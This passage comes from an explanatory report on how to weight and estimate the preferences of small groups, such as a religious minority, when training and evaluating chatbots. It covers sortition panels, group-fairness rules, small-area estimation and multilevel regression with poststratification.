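This equals the average of the hard version's objective over every panel the lottery could draw. In both versions, a rater's total weight does not depend on how many comparisons that rater made.

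The main test used a collection of 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had helped write and vote on. Sana and colleagues generated 40 questions per principle and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers five times for each question. The model trained on the hard panel came first. A model trained on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's builders had balanced to match the US population came second, followed by the soft version, then a model trained on all the raters without weights, and then the untrained model. The order was the same for all three model sizes. For the largest, the hard version beat the unweighted one 62% of the time, and the soft version beat it 52%.

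The experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from better representation. The two models trained on small groups took the top two places, but no model was trained on 145 raters drawn at random, so the advantage could come partly from using a smaller set of comparisons more often. Sana and colleagues retrained both with fewer steps, to match how far the other models' parameters had moved, and the ranking stayed the same. This makes the amount of training a less likely explanation, but it does not replace a test with a random panel. The soft version also differed from the unweighted one in both applying the lottery's probabilities and equalising the raters' total weights. And only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US study, so a British Methodist could fill a place meant to represent American Protestants.

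A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and finds that the benefit depends on the data. The hard panel was still best on PRISM, but the soft version was more competitive where choosing a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. The company would face this problem with M, because making twelve people 2% of a panel by selection alone would mean reducing the panel to 600 and discarding 1,400 raters.

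### Quotas for small groups and for "Other"

Sana and colleagues set no quotas for "Other" or "Prefer not to say", because sparse or ambiguous answers could have made the full set of quotas impossible to satisfy. Omitting the quota is sensible for "Prefer not to say", which does not describe a group with a known population share. But "Other" often contains real groups, and without a quota the panel can include far too many of their members or none.

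Suppose the named religions and the non-religious make up 97% of the population and "Other" makes up 3%. The named categories must fill at least 90% of their combined target, which is 87.3% of all seats. "Other" could therefore have from 0 to 18 of the 145 seats, although its proportional share is about 4.

The lottery's protection for individuals does not solve this. If M falls under "Other" and makes up 0.6% of the pool, the pool contains about eight of its members. If each had the average chance of selection, about 10%, M would get 0.8 seats on average, whereas 2% of the panel would be 2.9 seats. The soft version would also leave M with 0.6% of the total weight, the same share it had before any correction.

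Even a group with its own quota can be too small for the rule. For a group that is 1% of the population:

lowest number of seats = 145 × 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 1.3

highest number of seats = 145 × 0.01 × 1.1 ≈ 1.6

No whole number lies between these limits. The appendix reports no quota violations but does not explain how the researchers rounded the limits. If they rounded the lower limit down and the upper limit up, the group could have one or two seats, which is about 31% below or 38% above its target instead of within 10%. The problem can affect groups of up to about 3.1% of the population. M, at 2%, avoids it because its limits are 2.6 and 3.2, so it gets three seats.

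As with Prolific's census-matched samples, separate quotas do not guarantee representation for combinations of characteristics, such as young women in the example from *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) considers how many seats a group without a quota should get on average, and proposes choosing with equal probability among all panels that satisfy the quotas. This does not deliberately favour any such group, but if M is under-represented among the volunteers, it will probably be under-represented on the panel too.

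### Who chooses the chatbot

In the PRISM experiment where a panel of raters chose one chatbot for everyone, Kirk and colleagues also varied the panels' size and make-up. Each panel chose from 21 chatbots, picking the one it rated highest on average. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole US sample, and others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

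Smaller panels were more likely to choose a chatbot that the wider sample rated poorly. Panels of 100 men also made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than panels of 100 people drawn from everyone.

Whatever average rating across the whole sample one set as a target, an all-white panel was at least as likely as a representative one to choose a chatbot that reached it. Anyone judging the panels only by that average would have preferred the all-white ones, even though those panels led to worse results for non-white participants.

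The arithmetic behind a missing group explains how this can happen. A choice that makes everyone outside M one point happier and M 30 points less happy still raises the national average:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38 points

Kirk and colleagues found similar patterns in the British sample, and also when they measured how often people chose each chatbot rather than how highly they rated it. But they warn that the samples are small and may be unrepresentative in ways they did not measure. The groups also talked to the chatbots about different things, so an all-white panel may have favoured a chatbot that handled its members' topics well. The panels chose among existing chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of training a chatbot on their ratings.

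In the US sample, the most popular chatbot was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the options they saw (usually four). Better representation can improve the choice of a single chatbot, but many people will still prefer another.

### Proportional influence

Population weights give M 2% of the votes, but M may still have no influence on the chatbot's answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that if 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% another, standard training with no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point produces a model that always gives the first. Trained this way, the chatbot would never give the faith-affirming reply, which has 40.7% support. Developers usually set such a limit, which softens this effect.

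Kim and colleagues propose making the probability of each answer roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. The faith-affirming reply would then appear about 41% of the time. Their method estimates these shares from pairwise comparisons, without data on who belongs to which group, so it could work for groups that no questionnaire records. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But different populations can produce identical comparisons, so the method cannot always recover the exact shares.

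Proportional influence is relatively safe when a group is small, because an error in the answers of M's twelve members can affect only a small part of the result. But it treats users as interchangeable. A member of M would still receive the secular reply 59% of the time, and someone who wanted a secular reply would often receive a religious one.

### Equal weight for every group

A company could instead give each group the same influence, whatever its size. With two groups, M and everyone else, support for the faith-affirming reply rises to 57.5%, which reverses the majority. Each member of M counts as much as 166 people outside it, and the effective sample size falls from 1,936 to 48.

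This rule makes sense when the groups themselves are what matters, for example when checking whether a model represents ten religions equally well, because it prevents the largest religion from dominating the score. But the result depends on how people are divided into groups. If the company splits everyone outside M into nine groups with the same average opinion, then even though no one has changed their mind, M's influence falls from 50% to 10% and support falls to 43.5%.

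A compromise is to recruit each group in proportion to the square root of its population share, as Hadfield and Konya suggest. This would give M 250 of the panel's 2,000 places. The company could then weight M down to 2% for national results and still have a reasonably precise estimate for M itself.

### Priority for the worst-off group

Under the third rule, the company chooses the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst. Suppose chatbot A satisfies 40% of M and 80% of everyone else, and chatbot B satisfies 55% of M and 78% of everyone else:

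| Rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average by population share | 79.2% | 77.5% | A |
| Average with equal weight per group | 60.0% | 66.5% | B |
| Lowest group score | 40.0% | 55.0% | B |

Many people would consider B the fairer choice, since M gains 15 points and everyone else loses two. But the company has to estimate M's satisfaction from very few people. If twelve members rate A and another twelve rate B, A has roughly a one-in-six chance of looking better for M, and either of the last two rules would then probably choose it. With many small groups, one may look worst off only because its sample was unlucky. If 50 groups are all really 75% satisfied and twelve people are sampled from each, the lowest result will typically be five or six satisfied people out of twelve.

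In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found this weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that fits a separate reward model to each group and then maximises the lowest group's reward. They repeated an experiment in which most people preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data, ten times M's share, before the method served it roughly as well as the majority.

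A company does not have to choose between the plain average and the worst-off group. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula that can move gradually from one to the other. If U is how well the system serves a group, a simplified version is:

score = sum of (group's weight × U^ρ ÷ ρ)

When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As ρ becomes more negative, low values of U matter more, until the worst-off group decides the result. At ρ = −5, chatbot B wins even though M has only 2% of the weight.

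Ding and colleagues apply the idea to a limited budget for human ratings, where AI predicts the rest. They prove that maximising the average can leave one group badly served even when the budget could meet every group's minimum needs, and that suitable group weights can avoid this. In tests with mostly synthetic preferences, the method used real labels for 20% of the comparisons, prioritising a chosen group and people whose preferences the AI predicted poorly. This achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from labelling every comparison. But an analyst has to know at least roughly how badly the system serves M to give M the right priority.

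Population weights are the natural choice for a claim about what the country thinks. Before releasing a chatbot, the company should also look at the lowest group scores and their confidence intervals, and interview more people in any group that seems badly served. Training directly on the worst-off group's preferences is risky when they come from only twelve people.

Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this risk by learning from all the raters which features of an answer people care about, such as brevity or a positive tone. They use the minority's data only to estimate how much that group values each feature. Their method won up to 20% more comparisons than MaxMin-RLHF. It works best when the groups care about the same features to different degrees. If M cares about something that nobody else does, data from the other 1,988 raters cannot help to estimate it.

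## Small-area estimation: borrowing information for sparse groups

Raters outside group M can also help estimate what M thinks. Small-area estimation is a family of methods that estimate quantities for groups or places with little data by borrowing information from others. Government statisticians developed it for counties and districts. A national survey may interview only a dozen people in a small county, but officials still need the county's poverty rate to decide how much money it gets. The survey also covers thousands of other counties, and the government has tax and benefit records for every county. A statistician can work out how poverty relates to those records across the country, then use the small county's records to predict its poverty rate.

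The "areas" in small-area estimation can be demographic groups, as Pfeffermann (2013) notes in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*. Pfeffermann calls the name confusing because the difficulty comes from the size of the sample, not the size of the area. M's twelve raters pose the same problem as twelve interviews from a county.

### The Fay–Herriot model

The statisticians Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard model in 1979. They used it to estimate income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 people, and the Census Bureau adopted the method, as *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) recounts. It has two lines:

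direct estimate = true value + sampling error, which has variance s² ÷ n

true value = regression prediction + group effect, which has variance t²

As before, s² is the variance of individual answers and n is the number of respondents. The model treats the sampling variance, s²/n, as known. The regression prediction is the value expected from the group's characteristics, such as its age or education. The simplest version uses no characteristics and predicts the pooled average for every group. The group effect is the difference between a group's true value and its prediction, and t is the typical size of that difference.

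The final estimate is a weighted average of the two sources, where g is the weight on the group's own data:

estimate = g × direct estimate + (1 − g) × prediction

The sampling error and the group effect are independent, so their contributions to the expected squared error add up:

expected squared error = g² × (s² ÷ n) + (1 − g)² × t²

This is smallest when g × (s² ÷ n) = (1 − g) × t², which gives:

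g = t² ÷ (t² + s² ÷ n)

### Shrinking M's estimate

Suppose the raters also say whether they approve of a chatbot reply that advises a student to consult her parents before choosing a university. Nine of M's 12 members approve, compared with half of the whole panel. If t is 0.10 and s² is 0.25:

g = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.25 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.32

estimate = 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.68 × 0.50 ≈ 0.58

The typical error, the square root of the expected squared error, is about 8 percentage points. M's own average has a typical error of 14 points and the pooled average one of 10, so the combination is better than either. With more respondents, the estimate moves towards M's own answers:

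| Respondents from M | Weight on M's own data (g) | Estimate if 75% approve | Typical error | Typical error of M's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10.0 points | – |
| 12 | 0.32 | 58% | 8.2 points | 14.4 points |
| 40 | 0.62 | 65% | 6.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 100 | 0.80 | 70% | 4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 0.94 | 74% | 2.4 points | 2.5 points |

The prediction has the same influence as s² ÷ t² = 25 extra respondents, half of whom approve. It therefore gets about twice the weight of M's twelve members, but would get only a quarter of the weight of 100 members. A minimum-sample cutoff that substitutes the pooled average is a cruder version of the same calculation, which sets g to 0 below the cutoff and 1 above it.

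The 8-point error is an average over many groups like M, and it will be larger for a group whose views are very unusual.

The analyst has to estimate t from the differences between groups. Suppose the panel has 50 groups with 12 raters each, and the variance of their averages is 0.031. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 0.25 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.021, so the remaining 0.010 is an estimate of t². This calculation needs many groups. If the company compares only M with everyone else, it has almost no data from which to estimate t, and M's estimated approval depends on the value it chooses. A t of 5 points would put M's approval at 53%, and a t of 20 points would put it at 66%. For its state poverty figures, the Census Bureau averages the estimates over a range of plausible values of t, with more weight on those that fit the data better, according to its *State-Level Estimation Detail*.

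The estimate also depends on how the analyst calculates the sampling variance, s². If the analyst uses only M's twelve answers, s² falls from 0.25 to 0.19 and M's estimate rises to 60%. If all twelve had approved, s² would be zero and g would be 1, so the estimate would be 100% approval, with no shrinkage. Using a variance based on all the groups avoids this. The model also assumes that sampling errors follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of twelve yes-or-no answers. However, *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that statisticians have often applied the model successfully to such data.

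### Models of individual answers

The Fay–Herriot model uses one average per group. A unit-level model uses each person's answer and characteristics:

answer = prediction from the person's characteristics + group effect + individual error

Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988) introduced the best-known version in *An error-components model for prediction of county crop areas*, to estimate how much corn and soybeans farmers grew in 12 Iowa counties. For a sample of plots, they had both farmers' reports and satellite images. They worked out how the two were related, then used satellite data for each whole county to predict its crops, adjusting for counties where farmers reported more or less than the images suggested. The standard errors were considerably lower than those of the usual survey method. The US Department of Agriculture began calculating county crop areas with estimators of this kind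 in 1982.

A unit-level model can correct for M's raters being unlike the rest of M. Nine of the twelve are graduates, but suppose only 10% of M's members have degrees. Suppose also that 45% of graduates on the panel approve of the reply about consulting parents, compared with 57.5% of everyone else. Education alone would then predict 48% approval among M's twelve raters and 56% in M as a whole. The raters' actual approval was 75%, or 27 points above their prediction. The model adds about a third of this gap to the prediction for the whole group:

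estimate = 56% + 0.32 × (75% − 48%) ≈ 65%

This is 7 points higher than the estimate that ignored education. But the analyst needs to know how many of M's members have degrees, and the model assumes that education makes the same difference inside M as outside it.

Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) relax that assumption in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*. They work on school tests such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States, which does not report results for groups with fewer than 62 students. Their model estimates separately how much each relationship varies between areas, and borrows less where it varies more. In a simulation of the American test and in data from the international test PISA, the model's intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. A standard unit-level model produced narrower intervals that missed the true value far too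 often. A company that used the standard model could therefore understate the error in its estimate for M.

### Making group estimates add up

Once an analyst has adjusted every group separately, the results may no longer agree with a reliable figure for the whole population. Benchmarking changes them so that they do. Suppose the company's group estimates, weighted by population, imply that 48% of the country approves of a reply, but a large and trustworthy survey puts the figure at 50%. The simplest correction multiplies every group's estimate by the same number:

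benchmarked estimate for M = 58.1% × (50 ÷ 48) ≈ 60.5%

The Census Bureau makes this kind of adjustment twice, first scaling its state poverty estimates to match the national figure and then scaling the county estimates in each state to match the state figure. Scaling percentages this way can push them above 100%, for example by raising a group's approval from 97% to 101%. *Benchmarking Priors* (2026) describes two other approaches, which either impose the total as a constraint during estimation or build it into the model from the start.

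Benchmarking is done partly for political reasons. According to *Two-stage Benchmarking as Applied to Small Area Estimation* (2013), legislators often need to see that the estimates agree with the official total before they will trust them. Benchmarking also protects against a model that is wrong in the same direction for many groups. It does little to correct an error in M's estimate alone, because M is too small for that error to show in the total. The total has to come from a better source than the panel, because if offline people are missing from the panel, matching its total would spread the resulting bias to every group.

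Benchmarking does not work for every statistic. The Bureau does not benchmark its county estimates of median income, because matching them to a state's median would require a model of the whole distribution of incomes. Likewise, a company that models only averages could benchmark its raters' average score for a chatbot but not their median score.

### Poverty estimates and their auxiliary data

Pfeffermann warns that with very small samples, even the most elaborate model may help little unless its auxiliary variables (the characteristics used to make predictions) predict the outcome well.

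The US poverty estimates have unusually good ones. For the number of poor people in each county, the Census Bureau's *County-Level Estimation Details* lists five:

- the number of people on tax returns with income below the poverty line
- the number of people who receive food assistance
- the county's population
- the number of people on all tax returns
- the number of poor people in the 2000 census

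The Bureau fits the model to a year of the American Community Survey and makes predictions for 3,141 counties. Estimates for large states stay very close to their survey results, while those for small counties depend much more on the predictions. If the survey finds no poor children in a county, the county's child poverty estimate comes entirely from the prediction. The estimates help determine where federal money goes. The Bureau's *Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates* reports that the modelling reduces margins of error, especially in small areas.

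The World Bank's poverty maps rely on a census. Its researchers fit a model of household spending to a detailed survey and apply it to every household in the census, which asks about things like housing and education but not spending. The Bank's *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping* says one such method was its default for more than 15 years, helped by free-standing software that required no programming. In Chad, Guinea, Mali and Niger, which had no recent census, researchers have tried map and satellite data instead.

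These records work because they measure something very close to the outcome. Someone whose tax return shows an income below the poverty line is usually poor by the survey's definition too. No government keeps a comparable record of who would want a chatbot to affirm their faith.

### Language groups under the Voting Rights Act

The closest official case to group M concerns language. Under the US Voting Rights Act, a local area must offer election materials in another language if enough of its voting-age citizens (generally more than 10,000 or 5%) belong to a particular language group and speak limited English, and if those citizens' illiteracy rate is above the national rate. *Statistical Methodology (2021) for Voting Rights Act, Section 203 Determinations* (Slud, Franco and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Census Bureau estimated these numbers for 73 language groups, 51 of them American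 Indian or Alaska Native, in 7,859 local areas.

The Bureau used five years of survey data, but about 86% of the combinations of group and area had no respondents, and it made no estimate for them. Another 20,670 had exactly one respondent. For the rest, the model used data from members of the same language group in other places. Its predictors included the share of an area's residents who speak another language at home and the language group's figures elsewhere in the state.

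The Bureau considers an estimate unreliable if its standard error is more than about 60% of the estimate itself. These are the shares of estimates of the number of limited-English speakers that met this standard:

| Respondents | Local areas, direct | Local areas, model | American Indian areas, direct | American Indian areas, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| 11–20 | 9.4% | 46.1% | 1.4% | 63.1% |
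| 51–100 | 61.0% | 82.5% | 18.1% | 67.5% |

With about as many respondents as M has, the model produced roughly five times as many usable estimates for local areas, but more than half of the estimates were still unusable.

The standard errors depend on the model being right, so Slud and colleagues also added up the model's estimates over many areas and compared the sums with direct estimates, which are reliable for large totals. The model did worst where it had the least data. For one language group, its total for limited-English speakers in areas with four or fewer respondents was 47% above the direct estimate.

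Excluding the smallest samples made this worse. In 2016 the Bureau excluded areas with fewer than three or five respondents from the data used to fit the model for larger language groups. When Slud and colleagues tried a minimum of five again, the discrepancy grew from 47% to 67%, and most of the groups they checked showed the same pattern. Tiny samples evidently contained information about small communities that larger samples did not, and the Bureau dropped the minimum in 2021. This is another reason for the company to keep M's twelve rows.

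A catch-all "other" category caused difficulties here too. The calculation assumes that sampling errors in a group's size are unrelated to errors in the model's percentages. That assumption roughly held for 11 of the 12 language groups that Slud and colleagues tested. The exception was the group for American Indian and Alaska Native people whose tribe was not specified, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

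### Chatbot ratings from PRISM

Researchers have begun to use small-area estimation to evaluate AI systems. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested it on PRISM's 68,371 ratings of chatbot replies. They divided the ratings into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 chatbots and three types of conversation. They treated the full dataset as the population, so they knew every group's true average and could check the estimates against it.

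They sampled 10% of the ratings, about 108 per group. They asked a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to predict every rating in the dataset from the conversation, and recorded other features such as the length of the reply. Their method uses this information twice. If the sampled replies in a group look better than the group's replies as a whole, it lowers the group's average. It then shrinks the corrected average towards a Fay–Herriot prediction.

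On PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, the groups' own averages had a typical error of 2.5 points, and the new method reduced it to 1.5. In one sample that Kawano and colleagues examined in detail, the average width of the 95% intervals for the sparsest quarter of groups fell from 15 points to 7.

The language model's predictions of individual ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with the actual ratings. But its average predictions for the 63 groups had a correlation of 0.93 with the true averages, because many of its individual errors cancelled out. An auxiliary variable can therefore be valuable for predicting a group's average answer even if it predicts individual answers poorly.

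Shrinkage without auxiliary data helped much less. In a second test, Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 questions for each. Moving the estimates towards a common average barely improved them. The formula for g predicts this when groups differ widely, because t is then large and each group's estimate depends nearly entirely on its own data. The typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points when they added the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and information on which tasks belonged to the same benchmark.

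Borrowing first from related groups and then from everyone else seems sensible for M too, because a religious minority might have more in common with other religious minorities than with the whole country. But the results on PRISM were mixed. Letting groups that shared a chatbot borrow more from each other reduced the error from 2.3 to 1.9 points when the language model's predictions were the only auxiliary data, but increased it from 1.5 to 1.7 when the method also used features of the conversations.

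All these gains came from random samples. Kawano and colleagues also tested samples in which replies participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as other replies, which produced a bias typical of an online opt-in panel. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Borrowing from other raters recruited online and in the same language would not remove M's coverage bias either.

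### What could predict a group's values

PRISM's 63 groups are also groups of conversations, not of people. A language model can identify an unhelpful chatbot from a conversation, but it may not be able to predict how M's beliefs differ from everyone else's. To estimate values, an analyst needs something that predicts differences between populations.

Many censuses record education, age and language, and some record religion. Large surveys add religious attendance and opinions on related subjects, sometimes with enough respondents from a small group if the analyst combines several years. Suppose such a survey shows that M's members attend services far more often than average. Across the panel's 50 groups, attendance turns out to be a good predictor of support for the faith-affirming reply to the grieving user. It predicts 65% support in M, and t falls from 10 points to 5:

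g = 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.25 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.11

estimate = 0.11 × 75% + 0.89 × 65% ≈ 66%

The typical error is now about 5 points. A direct estimate would need 112 members of M to be as accurate. Without attendance data, the model would shrink M's 75% towards the pooled 40.2% and give an estimate of 51%. The company would then be unsure whether most of M wanted the faith-affirming reply.

The better prediction also reduces the influence of M's own raters, from 32% of the estimate to 11%. This seems harmless for corn or poverty, where people mainly care that the number is accurate. But a member of M might reasonably object to an estimate of M's values that comes mostly from people outside M who attend services. The company could answer that the alternatives are a very noisy average or the views of the whole country. It should still publish the weight beside the estimate, so readers can see how little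 of it comes from M.

Language models could supply the prediction when surveys do not. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) has models estimate the average judgment of a demographic subgroup, and compares their errors with the errors from averaging the judgments of one to ten real members. In the Fay–Herriot model, a prediction that is typically wrong by 10 points is as informative as 25 respondents, and one wrong by 20 points is as informative as about six. To estimate the typical error, the company has to compare the language model's predictions with the answers of groups that have plenty of respondents. It then has to assume that the predictions are as accurate for M as for those groups.

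## Multilevel regression with poststratification, step by step

A model of individual answers can adjust for having too many graduates among M's raters, and multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) can adjust for several such differences at once. It predicts the answer in every cell, such as young graduates in M, and then averages the cells in proportion to their known sizes in the population. *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) introduced the method for US pre-election polls, because a multilevel model could handle many more cells than classical weighting. Political scientists mostly use it to estimate opinion in each state from one national survey.

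### Building the population table

The analyst needs characteristics that both the survey and a reliable population source record in the same categories. *Introduction to Mister P*, an online tutorial, uses a 2018 survey that asked Americans whether employers should be able to decline to cover abortion in health insurance. The tutorial divides the population by five characteristics:

50 states × 6 age bands × 2 sexes × 4 ethnic categories × 5 levels of education = 12,000 cells

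The American Community Survey supplies the number of people in each cell. The tutorial fits its model to 5,000 respondents, so at least 7,000 cells have nobody in the sample.

Matching the survey to the population data can remove groups that the survey recorded. The tutorial leaves out religion, which the survey asked about, because the Census Bureau's data do not include it. The population data also lack the survey's "Middle Eastern" category, so the tutorial moves these respondents to "Other", along with Asian, Native American and mixed-ethnicity respondents. It also drops anyone who skipped a question the model uses. If the invented country's census did not record who belongs to M, the company would have to estimate M's cells from another large survey or leave M out of the table.

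*Voting patterns in 2016* (Trangucci, Ali and colleagues, 2018) studies support for Donald Trump using a larger table, which divides Americans by state, ethnicity, sex, marital status, age and education into 33,561 cells. The categories listed in the paper multiply to only 24,000, so the table must divide at least one characteristic more finely. With 56,946 respondents, there were fewer than two per cell on average. The researchers also tried adding each person's previous vote, but this spread the population too thinly across the table.

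Each row of their table contains the number of people in a cell, their chance of voting and their chance of choosing Trump if they vote. An illustrative row describes Black women with college degrees in Alaska:

400 people × 0.40 × 0.50 = 80 expected votes for Trump

A company could replace the chance of voting with the chance of using its chatbot. Weighting cells by their number of users would then estimate what the chatbot's users think, while weighting them by their number of adults would estimate what all adults in the country think. The two estimates for M could differ considerably if few of its older members use chatbots.

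### Fitting the model

Suppose the company wants to know how many people approve of the reply that advises a student to consult her parents. It models each rater's answer with a multilevel logistic regression:

Pr(yᵢ = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−ηᵢ)

ηᵢ = β + a_group[i] + a_age[i] + a_education[i]

- yᵢ is 1 if rater i approves of the reply and 0 otherwise, and Pr(yᵢ = 1) is the probability of approval.
- ηᵢ is the same probability on the log-odds scale, where 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. This scale keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.
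- β is the baseline for the whole panel.
- a_group[i], a_age[i] and a_education[i] are the effects of rater i's group, age band and level of education.

The model is multilevel because it treats the effects of each characteristic as draws from a bell curve:

a_group ~ normal(γ × z, σ_group)

a_age ~ normal(0, σ_age)

a_education ~ normal(0, σ_education)

The model estimates each σ, the typical size of the differences between categories, from the data. For groups, z is something the analyst knows about each group as a whole, such as the share who attend religious services weekly. γ measures how well z predicts the group's answers.

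The bell curve shrinks the estimated effects of sparse categories, much as the Fay–Herriot weight g does for group averages. In the tutorial's example, a survey has only ten Hispanic respondents, and none of them agree with a statement. An ordinary logistic regression would set the Hispanic effect to minus infinity and predict that no Hispanic person in the country agrees. A multilevel model would estimate a moderate negative effect. Analysts can also use structured priors to make neighbouring age bands share more information than distant ones.

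The group-level predictor z matters most for groups with few or no respondents. A small national survey may include nobody from Wyoming, but the model can still produce an estimate from Wyoming's region, its past Republican vote and the characteristics of its residents. Similarly, if the panel had no members of M, the model could still give the company an estimate for M, based entirely on other people's answers.

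### Predicting each cell and averaging

Once the analyst has fitted the model, it gives a prediction for every cell, including empty ones. The second formula averages them:

estimate = sum of (Nⱼ × θⱼ) ÷ sum of Nⱼ

Here j is a cell, Nⱼ is the number of people in it, and θⱼ is the predicted share who approve. Adding up all the cells gives a national estimate, and adding up only M's cells gives an estimate for M.

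To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the company uses only group and age, with two age bands. Half of M's members are old, but ten of its 12 raters are young. Nine of the ten young raters approve of the reply, and neither of the two old ones does. Suppose the fitted baseline β is 0, the effect for M is 0.32, and the effects for young and old are 0.52 and −0.52. The predictions are then about 0.70 for M's young members and 0.45 for its old ones:

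estimate for M = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575

These fitted values are invented. A real model would estimate them from the whole panel.

| Method | Young members | Old members | All of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 raters | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| Weighting the raters by age | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| MRP, with invented fitted values | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |

Weighting by age corrects the balance of young and old but makes two people count for half of M. MRP makes the same correction without estimating approval among old members of M at zero, because most of its information about age comes from the other 1,988 raters. If the effect for everyone outside M is about 0, the invented values imply that 63% of young people and 37% of old people outside M approve.

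Like the unit-level model, this one assumes that a characteristic makes the same difference inside M as outside it, though here the difference is measured on the log-odds scale. If only 20% of M's old members approve, M's true figure is 45% and the estimate is 12.5 points too high. The company can add an effect for each combination of group and age, which lets the age difference vary between groups. But M has only two old raters, so the model would probably shrink this effect almost to zero. Trangucci and colleagues included many such combinations, but they had nearly 57,000 respondents.

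MRP software can also calculate an uncertainty interval for an estimate. The tutorial draws 1,000 plausible sets of values for the model's effects, computes the estimate from each set and measures how much the results vary. It treats the population counts as exact, although they also come from a survey, and warns that this can make the intervals too narrow.

### Tests against elections and large surveys

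Elections are a rare chance to check estimates against what people actually did. Gelman and Little compared their estimates with state election results, and Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004) did the same for the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*. Lax and Phillips (2009) then tested MRP on same-sex marriage and presidential voting, and concluded that a national sample of about 1,400 could give respectable state estimates.

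Warshaw and Rodden (2010), in *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?*, tested MRP on smaller areas, congressional districts. They combined three surveys with more than 100,000 respondents and used about three-quarters of the answers to measure opinion in each district. They then drew samples of 2,500 to 30,000 people from the rest, 500 at each size, and compared MRP with direct estimates. Their table had 17,440 cells, with 40 combinations of sex, race and education in each of 436 districts.

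On same-sex marriage, MRP with 2,500 respondents (fewer than six per district) had a smaller average error than direct estimates with 30,000. MRP was closer than the direct estimate to the district's measured opinion in 81% of comparisons with the smallest sample and 57% with the largest. It also had a smaller average error on the other five issues at every sample size.

Warshaw and Rodden then compared the estimates with referendums on same-sex marriage in five states. For state senate districts, MRP's average error was 6.6 points, compared with 10.2 for direct estimates. For the larger congressional districts, it was 5.6 points, compared with 6.8. Most of the benefit came from facts about places, such as a district's average income or the share of evangelicals in its state. A model with these facts but no information on individuals' sex, race or education was generally almost as accurate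 as the full one.

All these studies started from surveys that aimed to be representative, but Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) used a sample that plainly wasn't. *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* describes how they ran a daily opt-in poll on the Xbox gaming platform for the 45 days before the 2012 presidential election, asking users whom they supported and for basic demographic details. After MRP, the results were in line with forecasts by leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls. The number of responses alone could not have produced these results. In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and still predicted the wrong winner.

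The Xbox result is encouraging for anyone who recruits raters online, but it depends on Xbox users voting much like other people in the same cell. The researchers could check this assumption against the election result. There is no similar vote to check estimates of how people think a chatbot should answer a grieving user.

### Why accuracy varies between questions

Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, suspected that the early tests had covered too few questions. They took 89 policy questions, each asked of at least 25,000 people in large surveys, and treated those respondents as the whole population. For each question they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, a size that leaves about half the states with fewer than 20 respondents. They then used MRP to estimate opinion in every state and correlated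 the estimates with the true state figures.

The average correlation ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. It was below 0.50 for 33 of the 89 questions. A researcher could therefore get good estimates of state opinion on one subject and nearly useless estimates on another from the same survey.

Two things explained most of the variation. One was how well the state-level predictors, the presidential vote and the share of evangelicals and Mormons, matched opinion on the question. The other was how much opinion differed between states compared with within them. If support ranges from 49% to 51% across the states, a small error can put them in the wrong order, but if it ranges from 20% to 80%, the order is much easier to recover. How well age, sex, race and education predicted individual answers made little difference.

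Thirteen questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the rest. This is encouraging for a dataset of values, which is likely to contain similar questions. But the predictors suited those subjects, since religion and voting are closely related to opinions on abortion. The same predictors might not predict whether people want a chatbot to give short answers or admit uncertainty.

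In *Mister P* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Lax and Phillips replied that analysts should never run MRP "blindly". They recommend choosing a state-level predictor with a real connection to the subject and checking that the model fits. With these steps, they expect a typical error of about 2.7 points per state with small samples. However, they say that the choice among a few good predictors, such as presidential vote or ideology, is not decisive. Buttice and Highton had used two of the most common predictors, and some questions may have no strong predictor.

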